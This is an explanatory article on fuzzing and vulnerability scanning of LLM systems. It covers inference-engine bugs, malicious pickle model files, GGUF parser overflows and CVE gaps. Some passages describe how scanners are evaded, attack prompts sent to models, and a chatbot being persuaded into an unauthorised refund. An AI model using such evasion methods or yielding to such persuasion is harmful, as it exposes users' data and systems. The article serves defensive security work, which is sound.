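# Fuzzing and vulnerability scanning of large language model systems

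## What are fuzzing and vulnerability scanning, and what is there to test in a language model system?

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of random, malformed or slightly altered inputs and watching for failures. Vulnerability scanning checks a system against a list of known flaws or attack inputs. Fuzzing can find unknown flaws, which scanning mostly can't, but scanning is quick, and the flaws it finds already have names and often fixes. Security teams used both methods on ordinary software for decades before trying them on systems built around large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text piece by piece. Most of such a system is ordinary software, and both methods work well on that part but rather badly on the model itself.

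### Miller's experiment

Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, got the idea for fuzzing while working on a Unix machine over a modem on a stormy night in 1988, according to the Wisconsin textbook chapter *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025). Noise on the phone line put stray characters into his commands, and the programs that read them crashed. He turned the idea into a class project, which three teams tried and one succeeded at.

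Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) reported the results in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which a journal published in 1990. Their program, named fuzz, produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and scripts fed these to 88 standard utilities, such as editors, compilers and mail programs, across seven versions of Unix. They tested only one utility on one of the versions. On the other six, between 24.5% (12 of 49, on IBM's AIX) and 33.3% (25 of 75, on a Hewlett-Packard system) of the utilities crashed or hung. AIX had gone through commercial product testing, but this does not seem to have made its utilities much more reliable.

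They traced the crashes to their causes where they had the source code. Most were mundane mistakes, such as writing past the end of an array or not checking whether a call had failed. One cause was a standard input routine that sets no limit on how much it reads. The Internet worm of 1988 had used the same routine as one of its main ways to spread.

Miller's fuzzing took little effort because of its oracle, the rule that decides whether a test run counts as a failure. His rule was that a program fails if it crashes or hangs and passes otherwise. As Miller explains in UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the program need not respond sensibly and can even exit quietly. Nobody has to work out the right answer for each input, so a script can test hundreds of programs unattended.

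The method still finds bugs. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) ran updated versions of the same simple tools and caused failures in 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS.

### The fuzzing loop

Most fuzzers have since become less random. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, surveyed the field and described a general loop behind nearly all of them. For a program that opens image files, it would go roughly like this:

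1. The fuzzer picks a seed, a starting input, from a pool. Here that is a small valid image.
2. It applies a mutation: it flips a few bits, cuts out a chunk, or replaces a length with an absurdly large number.
3. It runs the program on the result.
4. The oracle decides whether the run failed. If so, the fuzzer saves the input for a human to look at.
5. If the input made the program do something new, the fuzzer adds it to the pool as another seed, and the loop starts over.

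Miller's original tool had no pool and made every input from scratch. It was also a blackbox fuzzer, meaning that it could observe only the program's inputs and outputs. A greybox fuzzer also gets some information about what happens inside the program. In the common version, coverage-guided fuzzing, a special compiler adds small markers to the program so that the fuzzer can record which blocks of code each input reached. An input does "something new" if it runs code that no earlier input ran.

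This matters because programs check their input in stages. Random bytes almost never pass an image reader's first check, because a valid file must begin with a fixed signature. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a file that passes, and when a mutation happens to pass the next check too, the fuzzer detects the new coverage and builds on that file. Whitebox fuzzers also analyse the program's logic to work out which input would take the other branch. They are powerful but slow and hard to build, and the Wisconsin chapter lists none in common use.

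Coverage guidance has not made plain random input obsolete, though. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, fuzzed ten Linux utilities, each in its standard version and in a version that AI agents had written from the manual. Random input found 7 crashes and the coverage-guided fuzzer AFL++ found 10, with no crash in common. The comparison is a little unfair to AFL++, because three of the seven were in a text viewer it could not run in their set-up, but it also missed the other four.

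### Scanners and the CVE list

A vulnerability scanner checks for known flaws without a fuzzer's loop. It can read the names and versions of the software on a machine and look them up in a database of such flaws, or it can send a request that gets a telltale reply from a vulnerable system and check the reply. Either way, it can find only the flaws on its list.

For ordinary software, that list is based mainly on the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, so that the vendor, the scanner and the person installing the fix all use the same name for it. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that an attacker can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The identifier doesn't indicate severity, which a separate formula, CVSS, scores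 from 0 to 10.

The list is growing faster than people can maintain it. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the tracker CVE.ICU, which counted 48,150 CVEs for all of 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 by 14 November. In September, *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (SC Media, 2026) had reported a forecast of about 96,000 for the full year. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

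A scanner can do little with a CVE that doesn't list the affected products and versions. The US standards agency NIST used to try to add that information to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), NIST stopped trying in April 2026 and now routinely adds it only for flaws that attackers already exploit, software that the US government uses, and certain kinds of critical software, such as operating systems and web browsers. Software that runs language models is not among the kinds NIST names. A scanner that relies on this database alone could therefore miss a flaw in a model server months after its CVE became public.

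### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot where a parcel is. The message first reaches a gateway, a server that checks who sent it, limits how often they can send requests, and passes it on. Malformed input here is ordinary bad web traffic, such as a missing credential, an enormous header, or a body shorter than its declared length.

The inference engine, which sits behind the gateway, is the software that loads a model and runs it to answer requests. Two well-known engines are vLLM and llama.cpp. The engine's request parser reads the message together with settings such as the maximum length of the reply. A fuzzer can send it broken JSON (the usual text format for such requests), a word where a number belongs, or a negative length. Many engines also offer structured output, which forces the reply to match a pattern or grammar supplied by the caller. Accepting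 these patterns is riskier than it looks. Shafique and colleagues found a case in grep, the standard Unix search tool, where a short search pattern with many stacked repetition signs can require over 100 GB of memory before any searching starts. Engines that compile patterns from strangers need protection against the same kind of input.

Next, a chat template joins the shop's instructions, the earlier conversation and the new message into one text, with special markers to show who wrote what. A customer's message that contains something resembling a marker can cause problems here, as can a conversation with no messages. The tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, the units (often a word or part of one) that the model receives as numbers. Invalid character codes and invisible characters are the obvious inputs to test on the tokeniser. Some vocabularies also contain glitch tokens, which the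 model fails to process as the text they represent.

A scheduler decides which waiting requests the hardware processes together, and the KV cache stores intermediate results so that the engine need not recompute earlier text. A single request is rarely malformed input for either component, but combinations of requests can cause problems in both, such as when requests arrive at the same moment, share a long opening, or break off halfway. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* describes a similar technique for ordinary programs, in which the tester forces a program's parallel threads to run in unusual orders.

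The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Malformed input is hard to define here, because Manès and colleagues define fuzzing in terms of inputs outside what a program expects, and a chatbot is supposed to accept any text. Damaged text still counts as odd, but many of the inputs that matter are well-formed sentences that cause problems because of what they ask for.

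An output parser turns the tokens back into text and picks out any tool calls, which are requests by the model to run an outside function, here a search of the parcel database. Malformed input to the parser is text the model wrote, such as JSON that stops halfway or a call to a tool that does not exist. The tool receives arguments that the model wrote, possibly at the suggestion of a hostile customer, and the tool's output goes back into the model as new input. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in their first study, where several utilities were vulnerable because they passed raw input to another program. They advised checking such data before passing it on.

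The model file is also an input, which the engine loads before it serves any customer. The file contains the billions of numbers that make up the model and, in some formats, such as the GGUF format that llama.cpp uses, the vocabulary and chat template too. People routinely download model files from strangers. If a file's header declares more data than the file contains, a loader that doesn't check the size may read or write memory out of bounds, the same kind of array error as in 1990.

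### Two assumptions that fail at the model

Miller's oracle is still useful in most of these layers, though it misses a fair number of bugs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs that users had reported in five open-source engines. Over 35% showed up as something other than a crash, including wrong output, abnormal slowness, features that did not work, and hangs, though Miller's oracle would catch the hangs. The real share of bugs that don't cause a crash is probably higher, because people notice and report crashes but may mistake a subtly wrong answer for an ordinary model error. The study suggests some signs that a tester could check for automatically, such as garbled characters, replies of abnormal length and endlessly repeated phrases.

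The crash-or-hang oracle is close to useless for testing the model itself, because the software can leak a customer's address in a reply without crashing or hanging. The Wisconsin chapter points out that a Java compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass a classic fuzz test. This is tolerable for compilers because other tests check their output, but the output is nearly all there is to check in a language model, and somebody first has to decide what a bad output is. Code that attacks a computer is a failure from a homework helper but may be the purpose of a tool for security researchers. Even with the policy settled, detecting violations automatically is a severe and open problem, according to *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), which presents a scanner that sends known attack prompts to models.

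Code coverage is also a poor guide for fuzzing a language model, because the engine runs much the same code whatever the prompt is about. Coverage barely distinguishes a harmless question from a successful attack, so the fuzzer needs some other signal. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media* (He, Tang and Chen, 2026) describes a fuzzer that rewrites posts to change how a model classifies their political stance. It keeps the rewrites that lower the model's confidence in its first answer.

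The other assumption is that repeating a test gives the same result. Ordinary software occasionally violates it. When Shafique and colleagues used AFL++, some of the failures it reported depended on timing and did not reproduce, so they replayed each input and counted only the failures that recurred. Fuzzers are themselves random, and researchers have been careless about that. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. That randomness affects how long the search takes, but once a fuzzer has found an input that crashes the program, the same input normally keeps crashing it.

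A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Even without random sampling, tiny rounding differences between batches of requests can change which token is picked when the top candidates are nearly tied. If a prompt gets a forbidden answer 5% of the time and runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is 0.95ⁿ. This is 95% for a single run, and it takes 59 runs to bring it below 5%. One clean result is therefore very weak evidence that the prompt is safe, and one bad reply shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

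### Flaws and weaknesses

A test of a language model system can find both software flaws and behavioural weaknesses. Shafique and colleagues traced each software failure they debugged to a bug at a specific line of code, and correcting that line makes the input that triggered the crash harmless. A behavioural weakness is a tendency of the model to respond badly to some class of inputs, so there is no single line to correct. Developers can reduce the rate of bad responses with further training or filters, but they can rarely show that it has reached zero.

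The CVE system was developed for software flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) points out that a reported issue in a machine learning model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity, unlike a report of a buffer overflow. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that an individual model is usually the wrong scope for a CVE, and that the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around it. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it has an interest in this position. The position still seems right for most cases, because people use a CVE entry to find out which version to replace, and a model's failure rate, which changes with wording and settings, does not fit that form well.

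Real incidents can involve both kinds of problem. Suppose the shop's chatbot can also issue refunds, and a customer persuades it to refund somebody else's order. The model gives in to this kind of persuasion at some rate, which will be different in the next version of the model. The refund tool's failure to check whose order it is refunding is a software flaw that a few lines of code would fix.

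## How do scanners find known flaws in the software around a model?

Scanners find most known flaws by version matching, or looking up each program's version in a database of flaws. General-purpose scanners aren't very good at this for AI software, partly because their databases have few entries for it. Zhuque Lab, a security research group at the Chinese internet company Tencent, built a free scanner called AI-Infra-Guard to fill the gap. According to Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard*, the scanner checks for more than 1,600 CVEs in services such as vLLM, Ollama (which runs language models on a user's own machine) and ComfyUI (which runs image-generation workflows).

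### Version matching

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. The scanner first identifies the program by sending ordinary web requests to the target and comparing the replies with 107 fingerprint rules, each of which describes what one program's replies look like. The rule for Dify, a platform for building chatbots, matches if the page title is "Dify" or the page's icon is the one Dify uses.

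Once a rule matches, the scanner sends another request and reads the version number from the reply. This can take several steps. For MLflow, a program that records machine learning experiments, the scanner has to load the home page, find the script file the page links to, download that file and search it for the version.

AI projects also number their releases in odd ways, so the scanner converts each version into a form it can compare. The llama.cpp build b7824 becomes 7824. A release candidate such as 1.0.0rc1 becomes 1.0.0, a development version such as 2.3.dev becomes 2.3.0, and "latest" becomes a number higher than any real version.

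The scanner then checks the software's version against its rules for known flaws. If the developers fixed a flaw in version 0.8.0, the rule for that flaw matches every version below 0.8.0. The scanner reports each match with a severity, a suggested fix and the CVE number if there is one, and deducts points from an overall security score.

In mid-2026 the scanner had 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 programs, spread very unevenly. NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.15* (2026), the release notes for a June version, reports 655 rules for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and nine, up from three, for the inference engine llama.cpp. A large total therefore doesn't mean that the scanner covers any particular inference engine well.

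The AI-Infra-Guard team told Help Net Security that false positives in version matching depend purely on the accuracy of the fingerprints. The idea is that once the scanner has correctly identified a program and its version, it only compares two version numbers, so a false alarm must come from getting the program or version wrong.

The scanner usually checks a program's version before reporting a flaw, but it makes some deliberate exceptions. Yang and colleagues count 87 rules that have no version condition, so they match every copy of a program. When the scanner can't find the version, it reports all the flaws on its list for that program to avoid missing any. A fully patched server that hides its version can therefore get a long list of flaws it doesn't have.

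The team's point also doesn't cover flaws that the scanner misses, some of which it misses because of how it converts version numbers. A development copy of version 2.3 may be older than the fix that went into 2.3.0, but the scanner treats it as 2.3.0. A server that gives its version only as "latest" counts as newer than any fix, even if somebody installed it a year ago. Mistakes in the rules can also cause misses. NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.5.0* lists corrections to program names that did not match the fingerprints because of capital letters, repairs to four rule files with syntax errors, and the removal of four CVE rules that had no fingerprint. A rule with no matching fingerprint never applies, so the user sees a clean report.

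### Checks that send a test request

A scanner can avoid some of these problems by testing for the flaw directly. For example, AI-Infra-Guard looks for exposed configuration files by requesting the addresses where they tend to end up by accident. It reports a finding only if the reply is a configuration file or, for a credentials file, only if the reply contains something that looks like a real key. The request does no harm, since it only reads what the server would give to anybody. Missing logins are even easier to detect, because the scanner only has to identify a server and check that it can use it without a password.

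Yang and colleagues call these findings "verified" and distinguish them from "version-based" findings and from "inferred" ones, which are based only on the program's identity. People reading a scan report should probably make the same distinction, because a verified finding is close to proof, while an inferred one may be little more than a reminder to check the version by hand.

Active checks take more work, though, because somebody has to write a separate test for each flaw. A harmless test also isn't always possible. For example, the only certain way to show that a server leaks the contents of its memory may be to trigger the leak.

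### Malicious model files

None of this examines the model files that people load into these programs, and those files can themselves contain attacks. The main risk is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it with arguments stored in the file. Model libraries need this to rebuild their own kinds of object, but the format doesn't restrict which functions a file can call. An attacker can therefore write a file that calls a function to run system commands when somebody loads the model, before they have sent it a prompt.

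*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious pickle files that researchers have found on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. These files stole credentials, collected information about the machine or gave the attacker remote control of it. Developers of large language models now mostly use safer formats, such as safetensors, which stores only the model's numbers. But 44.9% of the popular repositories that Kellas and colleagues checked in March 2025 still contained pickle files. People who adapt a language model and share the result often add a pickle file that holds their training settings, even when the original model had none.

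There are roughly three ways to catch a malicious pickle file:

- **Reading the instructions without running them.** PickleScan and ModelScan list the functions that a file imports and compare them with a denylist of dangerous ones. Fickling uses an allowlist of safe ones instead.
- **Loading the file and watching what happens.** ModelTracer records the requests that the file makes to the operating system, such as starting another program. This is slower and should happen on an isolated machine.
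- **Restricting the loader.** PyTorch, the most common library for building models, now by default refuses to load a file that calls anything outside a short allowlist. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, works out a separate allowlist for each model library.

Kellas and colleagues tested several of these tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) later reported results for PickleScan and Fickling on the same files.

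| Tool | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

The denylist scanners seem to do reasonably well here. Of the nine files ModelScan missed, five used functions that weren't on its denylist and three fetched their payload only while running. Its false alarms came from getattr, a basic Python function that is useful to attackers but that harmless models also call often. ModelTracer missed so many files because it monitors only four kinds of request, and not file reads or writes.

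Other harmless files cause many more false alarms. *DITTO* (2026) reports that PickleScan flagged 177 of 697 harmless models (25.4%), mostly because of that same function. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan leaves some of the judgement to users by listing the functions that a file imports. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that people who see such warnings on one harmless model after another will eventually stop reading them.

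The denylist scanners do far worse against attackers who try to evade them. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways in which five common libraries can end up loading pickle data, many of them through compressed files or archives inside other archives. All four scanners they tested missed 19 of the 22. They also found 133 functions, in Python itself and in popular libraries, that attackers could use in place of the obvious ones. The best scanner, an online service from Protect AI, missed 89% of these, and the other three missed nearly all. Protect AI has since updated its service in response to some of the findings, so the exact figures are out of date. The problem remains because Python has an enormous number of functions and a denylist has to include every dangerous one.

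Scanners did even worse in *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026), which put the dangerous code in a separate package or file and had the model file call it. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the 3,000 malicious models made this way. ModelTracer caught 2,681 (89%), probably because the test payloads mostly ran system commands, which it monitors. PyTorch's restricted loader caught all 2,000 models in two of the variants but only 39 of the 1,000 in the third, which tampered with a component on the allowlist. The attacks require the victim to install the extra package or file, so these results don't mean that PickleScan and ModelScan catch nothing in practice. But people often install extra packages to run a downloaded model, and a scanner that reads only the model file can't check those packages.

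Scanners can also fail without reaching a verdict. Liu and colleagues found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error partway through a file, and seven of them worked against all four scanners. Results for Fickling vary widely between studies, perhaps for a similar reason. In the table, it caught only 2 of the 84 malicious files and failed to parse many files. In *ShadowPickle*, it flagged all 3,000 malicious models, but also 2,834 of 3,000 harmless ones. *Beyond F1* (2026) proposes counting incomplete scans and errors separately from "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, which seems sensible. A system that uses a scanner to decide which files to accept should block any file the scanner can't finish reading.

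The scanners also have security flaws. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three critical ones in PickleScan that let malicious models through. One of them, according to The Hacker News (2025), involved only the file's extension and has its own CVE.

### Flaws without a CVE

GGUF files, unlike pickle files, don't contain instructions to run, so a scanner has no dangerous calls to look for. A GGUF file can still do damage if the program that reads it has a bug. In May 2026 the security company Cyera published a serious bug of this kind in Ollama and named it Bleeding Llama.

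A GGUF file stores the model's numbers in blocks called tensors and declares the size of each. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that Ollama used the declared size without checking it when converting an uploaded model to a more compact number format. If the file declared a tensor much larger than the data it contained, Ollama read past the end of the data into other parts of the server's memory and saved what it read in the new model. An attacker could then use Ollama's normal model-sharing feature to send themselves that model, which might contain other users' conversations, API keys and a company's private instructions to its chatbot. The attack didn't need a password. The affected code is written in Go, which normally prevents this kind of error, but The Hacker News reports that the developers had used a package that bypasses Go's memory protections.

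Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. It blames Ollama's default settings, which it says accept connections from any network. But according to the CVE entry reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), Ollama by default accepts connections only from the same machine, though many people use a documented setting that allows connections from other machines.

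Ollama's developers fixed the flaw fairly quickly, in version 0.17.1, but they didn't present the release as a security update, so people running Ollama had no particular reason to hurry to install it. @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由* (2026), based on an account by the security company Echo, reports that Cyera asked MITRE, which operates the CVE system, for a CVE after the fix came out. The request sat unresolved for months, and during that time the flaw did not appear in scanners or vulnerability feeds. Cyera eventually turned to Echo, which can assign CVEs itself. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), Echo reserved the number on 30 April and published the entry on 4 May, with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

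This account reflects well on Echo, which is also its source, but the CVE's dates are on record. NIST also followed up quickly. Its database has a full analysis of the entry, which it last changed on 11 May. The long delay came before the CVE existed, when NIST had nothing to analyse.

A scanner doesn't need a CVE to report a flaw. Some of AI-Infra-Guard's rules cover problems that have no public advisory. Its developers could have written a rule for Ollama versions below 0.17.1 on the day of the release if they had known that it fixed something serious, but hardly anybody outside Ollama and Cyera did. A cruder tool that warns about any outdated program would have flagged those versions, along with many others that don't matter.

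Public flaws can also lack a CVE. *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to the public oss-security mailing list on 15 May 2026, describes six flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF parsers and rates one critical, two high and three medium. The critical flaw is a missing upper limit on a number in the file, which can cause an integer overflow on 32-bit systems. The post calls this flaw a "CVE candidate" but gives no CVE number for any of the six. It gives the same date for discovery and publication, so llama.cpp's developers probably had little or no warning.

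Version matching is of little use here because the post lists every version since the third revision of the GGUF format as affected and names no fixed version. A scanner could only flag every copy of llama.cpp. It's also hard to know how seriously to take the six flaws, because the ratings are the poster's own and the post doesn't mention any confirmation from the developers. It's unclear whether anyone has since assigned CVEs to the flaws or disputed them. AI-Infra-Guard added six CVE rules for llama.cpp on 25 June, but the release notes don't identify the CVEs, and the rules may well be for six other flaws.

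### One flaw in six projects

Two of the six flaws show how easily similar code can diverge. llama.cpp has a main parser in C++ and a second one in Python. According to the advisory, both lack the upper limit whose absence causes the critical flaw, but only the C++ parser rejects tensors with more than four dimensions. A fix to one parser doesn't protect the other unless somebody remembers to copy it, which is much harder when the copies belong to different organisations.

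*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) traces one flaw through six AI projects. Oligo Security, where Lumelsky works, found the flaw in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. Parts of such a system often run as separate processes, sometimes on separate machines, and send each other messages. Llama Stack did this with the ZeroMQ messaging library, using a convenience function that unpickles whatever arrives. The connection had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it over the network could send a pickle file as a message and run code on the server, without persuading anyone to download a model.

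Meta replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2024-50050. Oligo then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Some of it was plainly copied, as SGLang's vulnerable file begins with a comment that it is adapted from vLLM, and Max Server's code was adapted from both.

A version matcher treats these as unrelated programs. TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and Max Server each got its own CVE in 2025. When Oligo published its account that November, Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched, SGLang had only incomplete fixes, and neither had a CVE for the flaw. If a company ran both vLLM and SGLang at the time, with the same faulty logic in each, a scanner could flag vLLM but miss SGLang, because nothing in vLLM's CVE would make it look for copies of the flaw.

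Even the vLLM result would need some interpretation. According to The Hacker News, vLLM's developers made a newer engine the default and left the old one in place without repairing its faulty code. Whether a server is vulnerable therefore depends on which engine its operator has chosen, and the version number doesn't show that.

Searching for the pattern itself would work better, and is more or less how Oligo found the other projects. Anyone with the source code can look for places where a program unpickles data from the network, whatever the program is called. The pattern is harder to detect from outside. Oligo recognised ZeroMQ connections by the fixed bytes they begin with and found thousands open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers. But those bytes don't show whether a program unpickles what it receives, only that it uses ZeroMQ, and sending it a pickle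 to find out would mean running code on somebody else's machine.

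## What do malformed model files reveal?

Malformed GGUF files have mostly exposed one kind of mistake in llama.cpp, where the parser allocates memory based on numbers in the file without checking them properly. The developers have fixed it several times since January 2024, but researchers have kept finding it in nearby code.

### The GGUF format

A GGUF file has four parts, which the parser reads in order:

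1. The header is 24 bytes long. It contains a four-byte signature that marks the file as GGUF, a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. The metadata describes the model, including its architecture, its vocabulary and usually its chat template.
3. The tensor descriptions give each tensor's name, its dimensions (four at most), its number format and the place where its data starts.
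4. The data is the model's numbers, which make up nearly all of a normal file.

Model files usually give the size of each item before its contents. According to the format description on Mintlify, a documentation site, each string begins with its length as a 64-bit number, and each list with its number of items. The parser can then reserve the right amount of memory before reading the contents, but trusting these numbers without checking them is unsafe, since anyone can write a file that declares a million tensors and describes only two. In *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, Willison quotes Neil Archibald of the data company Databricks, who found that the library llama.cpp is built on "performs insufficient validation on the input file".

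A huge declared size can make the parser run out of memory. More dangerously, it can cause an integer overflow, which makes the parser reserve too little memory. Computers store integers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that doesn't fit wraps round and starts again from 0. An eight-bit number can hold 0 to 255, so 256 becomes 0 and 257 becomes 1.

Suppose a program that stores sizes in eight bits reads a file that declares 43 entries of 6 bytes each. The entries need 43 × 6 = 258 bytes, but the largest number eight bits can hold is 255, so the result wraps around to 258 − 256 = 2 and the program reserves only 2 bytes. When it copies in the entries, the other 256 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A file with 42 entries needs 252 bytes and loads correctly, so tests with normal files might never reveal the bug. If the overwritten memory includes the address of the code to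 run next, an attacker may be able to take control of the program.

Cisco Talos' *CVE-2024-21825* describes a 64-bit integer overflow in llama.cpp. To load a list of strings, the parser read the number of strings from the file, multiplied it by the 16 bytes needed to track each one, and reserved that much memory. The product wraps around only above about 18 quintillion, which no legitimate file would reach, but an attacker can put any number in the file's eight-byte count field. The file doesn't have to contain that many strings, because the parser stops writing once it fails to read the next one.

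### Structure-aware fuzzing

Random bytes work as poorly for fuzzing model files as they do for image files, because they match GGUF's four-byte signature only about once in 4.3 billion tries. A structure-aware fuzzer avoids this problem by using the format's rules to damage one part of a file while leaving the rest valid.

Crucible, a free fuzzer from Halo Forge Labs, mutates GGUF model files. According to Crucible's *Mutation Engine*, the fuzzer splits a valid seed file into its fields, applies one to three mutations, and writes the result to a file. It chooses from 46 kinds of mutation. About 70% of its choices target the metadata and the tensor descriptions, where researchers have found most past flaws.

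Many of the mutations change a single field, for example by giving a tensor more dimensions than the format allows. Others make two fields inconsistent. The header may declare more tensors than the file describes, or a tensor's dimensions may require more data than the file contains, which is the mismatch behind Bleeding Llama. According to Crucible's *Mutation Strategies*, the fuzzer normally corrects the header's counts after each round of changes, but must skip that step when the counts are meant to be wrong.

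Crucible also needs a better oracle than Miller's, because a program that writes a few bytes past the end of its memory often keeps running without crashing. So it builds the parser with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that stops a program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Cisco Talos used the same tool to confirm the string-list flaw, catching an eight-byte write immediately after a 192-byte block.

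Crucible exaggerates how badly ordinary fuzzers do. It claims that a random bit flip has a 99.99% chance of damaging the signature, version or counts, but those fields take up only 24 bytes. In a one-megabyte file, a random flip would hit them about once in 40,000 tries. Random flips are still a poor way to test the parser, because nearly all the others would change a weight, which makes no difference to it. A coverage-guided fuzzer that starts from a tiny valid file would do better, but inserting one byte into a string would still shift every field after it, and the parser would probably reject the file.

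The published results are modest so far. Crucible lists three flaws, all in stable-diffusion.cpp, an image generator that shares code with llama.cpp. All three crash the program, and the project fixed them together in April 2026. Two were in the code that loads safetensors files, so a format that is safe from hidden instructions can still have a fragile parser. In one, the developers had written a check for invalid JSON, but the JSON library shut the program down before the check ran. The third was in a GGUF reader that reserved memory for a metadata name according to its declared length, with no upper limit.

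Crucible gives no CVE numbers for these flaws. The total is probably higher, because Crucible lists a flaw only after the developers have fixed it, and its other pages mention more serious flaws in llama.cpp's code for running a model across several machines.

Crucible calls itself the first structure-aware fuzzer for model files. That may be true, but llama.cpp has had other fuzzers. *Fuzz introspector* (2026), a coverage report from Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, shows fuzzers running on llama.cpp's grammar parser and chat templates in April 2026.

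One way to test a fuzzer is to see whether it rediscovers known flaws in old versions of a program. Crucible's *Fuzzing llama.cpp* suggests doing this with a 2024 flaw in how the parser reads strings, but it recommends build b3561, which came out months after the developers had fixed that flaw. Because the flaw is no longer in that build, someone who fails to find it there learns nothing about the fuzzer.

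### Three calculations and three repairs

Cisco Talos published five flaws in the GGUF parser in February 2024. Three were the multiplication mistake described above, involving the numbers of strings in a list, tensors and metadata entries. In the fourth, the parser added one to a string's declared length before reserving memory, and that sum could also wrap. In the fifth, the parser had room for four dimensions per tensor but accepted more, and wrote the extra ones over neighbouring data.

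Crucible's *Known CVEs* is a useful history of these flaws and the later ones, though it needs checking against the official records. Its timeline lists all five Talos flaws as integer overflows, but Cisco Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) classes the dimension flaw as an ordinary buffer overflow. The difference matters because repairing this flaw requires only an upper limit. The May 2026 advisory on oss-security reported that the Python parser still lacked this limit more than two years later.

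Crucible also notes that the developers patched all five flaws on the same day. The quick patch was probably a response to Databricks, which had independently found some of the same flaws and, according to Willison, reported them on 23 January 2024. Talos contacted the developers on 29 January and saw a patch that day, but never got a reply.

The later flaws are all in the calculation of how much memory the tensors need. The parser does this in three steps:

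1. It works out the size of each tensor from its dimensions and number format.
2. It adds that size to a running total.
3. It uses the total to work out how much memory to reserve.

Each of the three steps could overflow, and the developers repaired them one at a time.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), a record on the site of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 10 July 2025 as the publication date of a flaw in how a running total is calculated. The fix checks before each addition that the new total will still fit.

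That check didn't cover the final step. In the eight-bit example, a total of 250 fits and passes the check. If the program then adds 10 bytes for its own records before it reserves the memory, it gets 260, which wraps to 4. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-27940 llama.cpp* (2026) places the second flaw in this last calculation. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), the earlier fix "overlooked some areas", and an attacker could write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of the reserved memory.

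The check on the total also relied on each tensor's size being calculated correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) explains that, for certain dimensions, the function that calculates a tensor's size could return 4 megabytes when the true size was in exabytes (an exabyte is a trillion megabytes). Counting the tensor as only 4 megabytes kept the total small enough to pass the check.

The developers repaired the deeper flaw, in the first step, in build b7824, and the final-step flaw only in b8146. Anyone who updated to a build between the two was still exposed to the final-step flaw. The order of repairs conflicts with Crucible's account, in which researchers got past one repair and then found a deeper way around it. The publication dates do fit that account, since the final-step flaw was published on 12 March 2026 and the first-step flaw on 24 March.

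Each repair seems to work for the calculation it covers, but it was made in response to a particular report, and nobody appears to have checked the rest of the function for the same mistake. A more general rule would have stopped all four of the 2024 integer overflows. A file can't contain more list items than it has bytes left, so the parser could compare every declared count with the remaining length of the file before multiplying anything. Tensor sizes need more care, because several dimensions multiply together.

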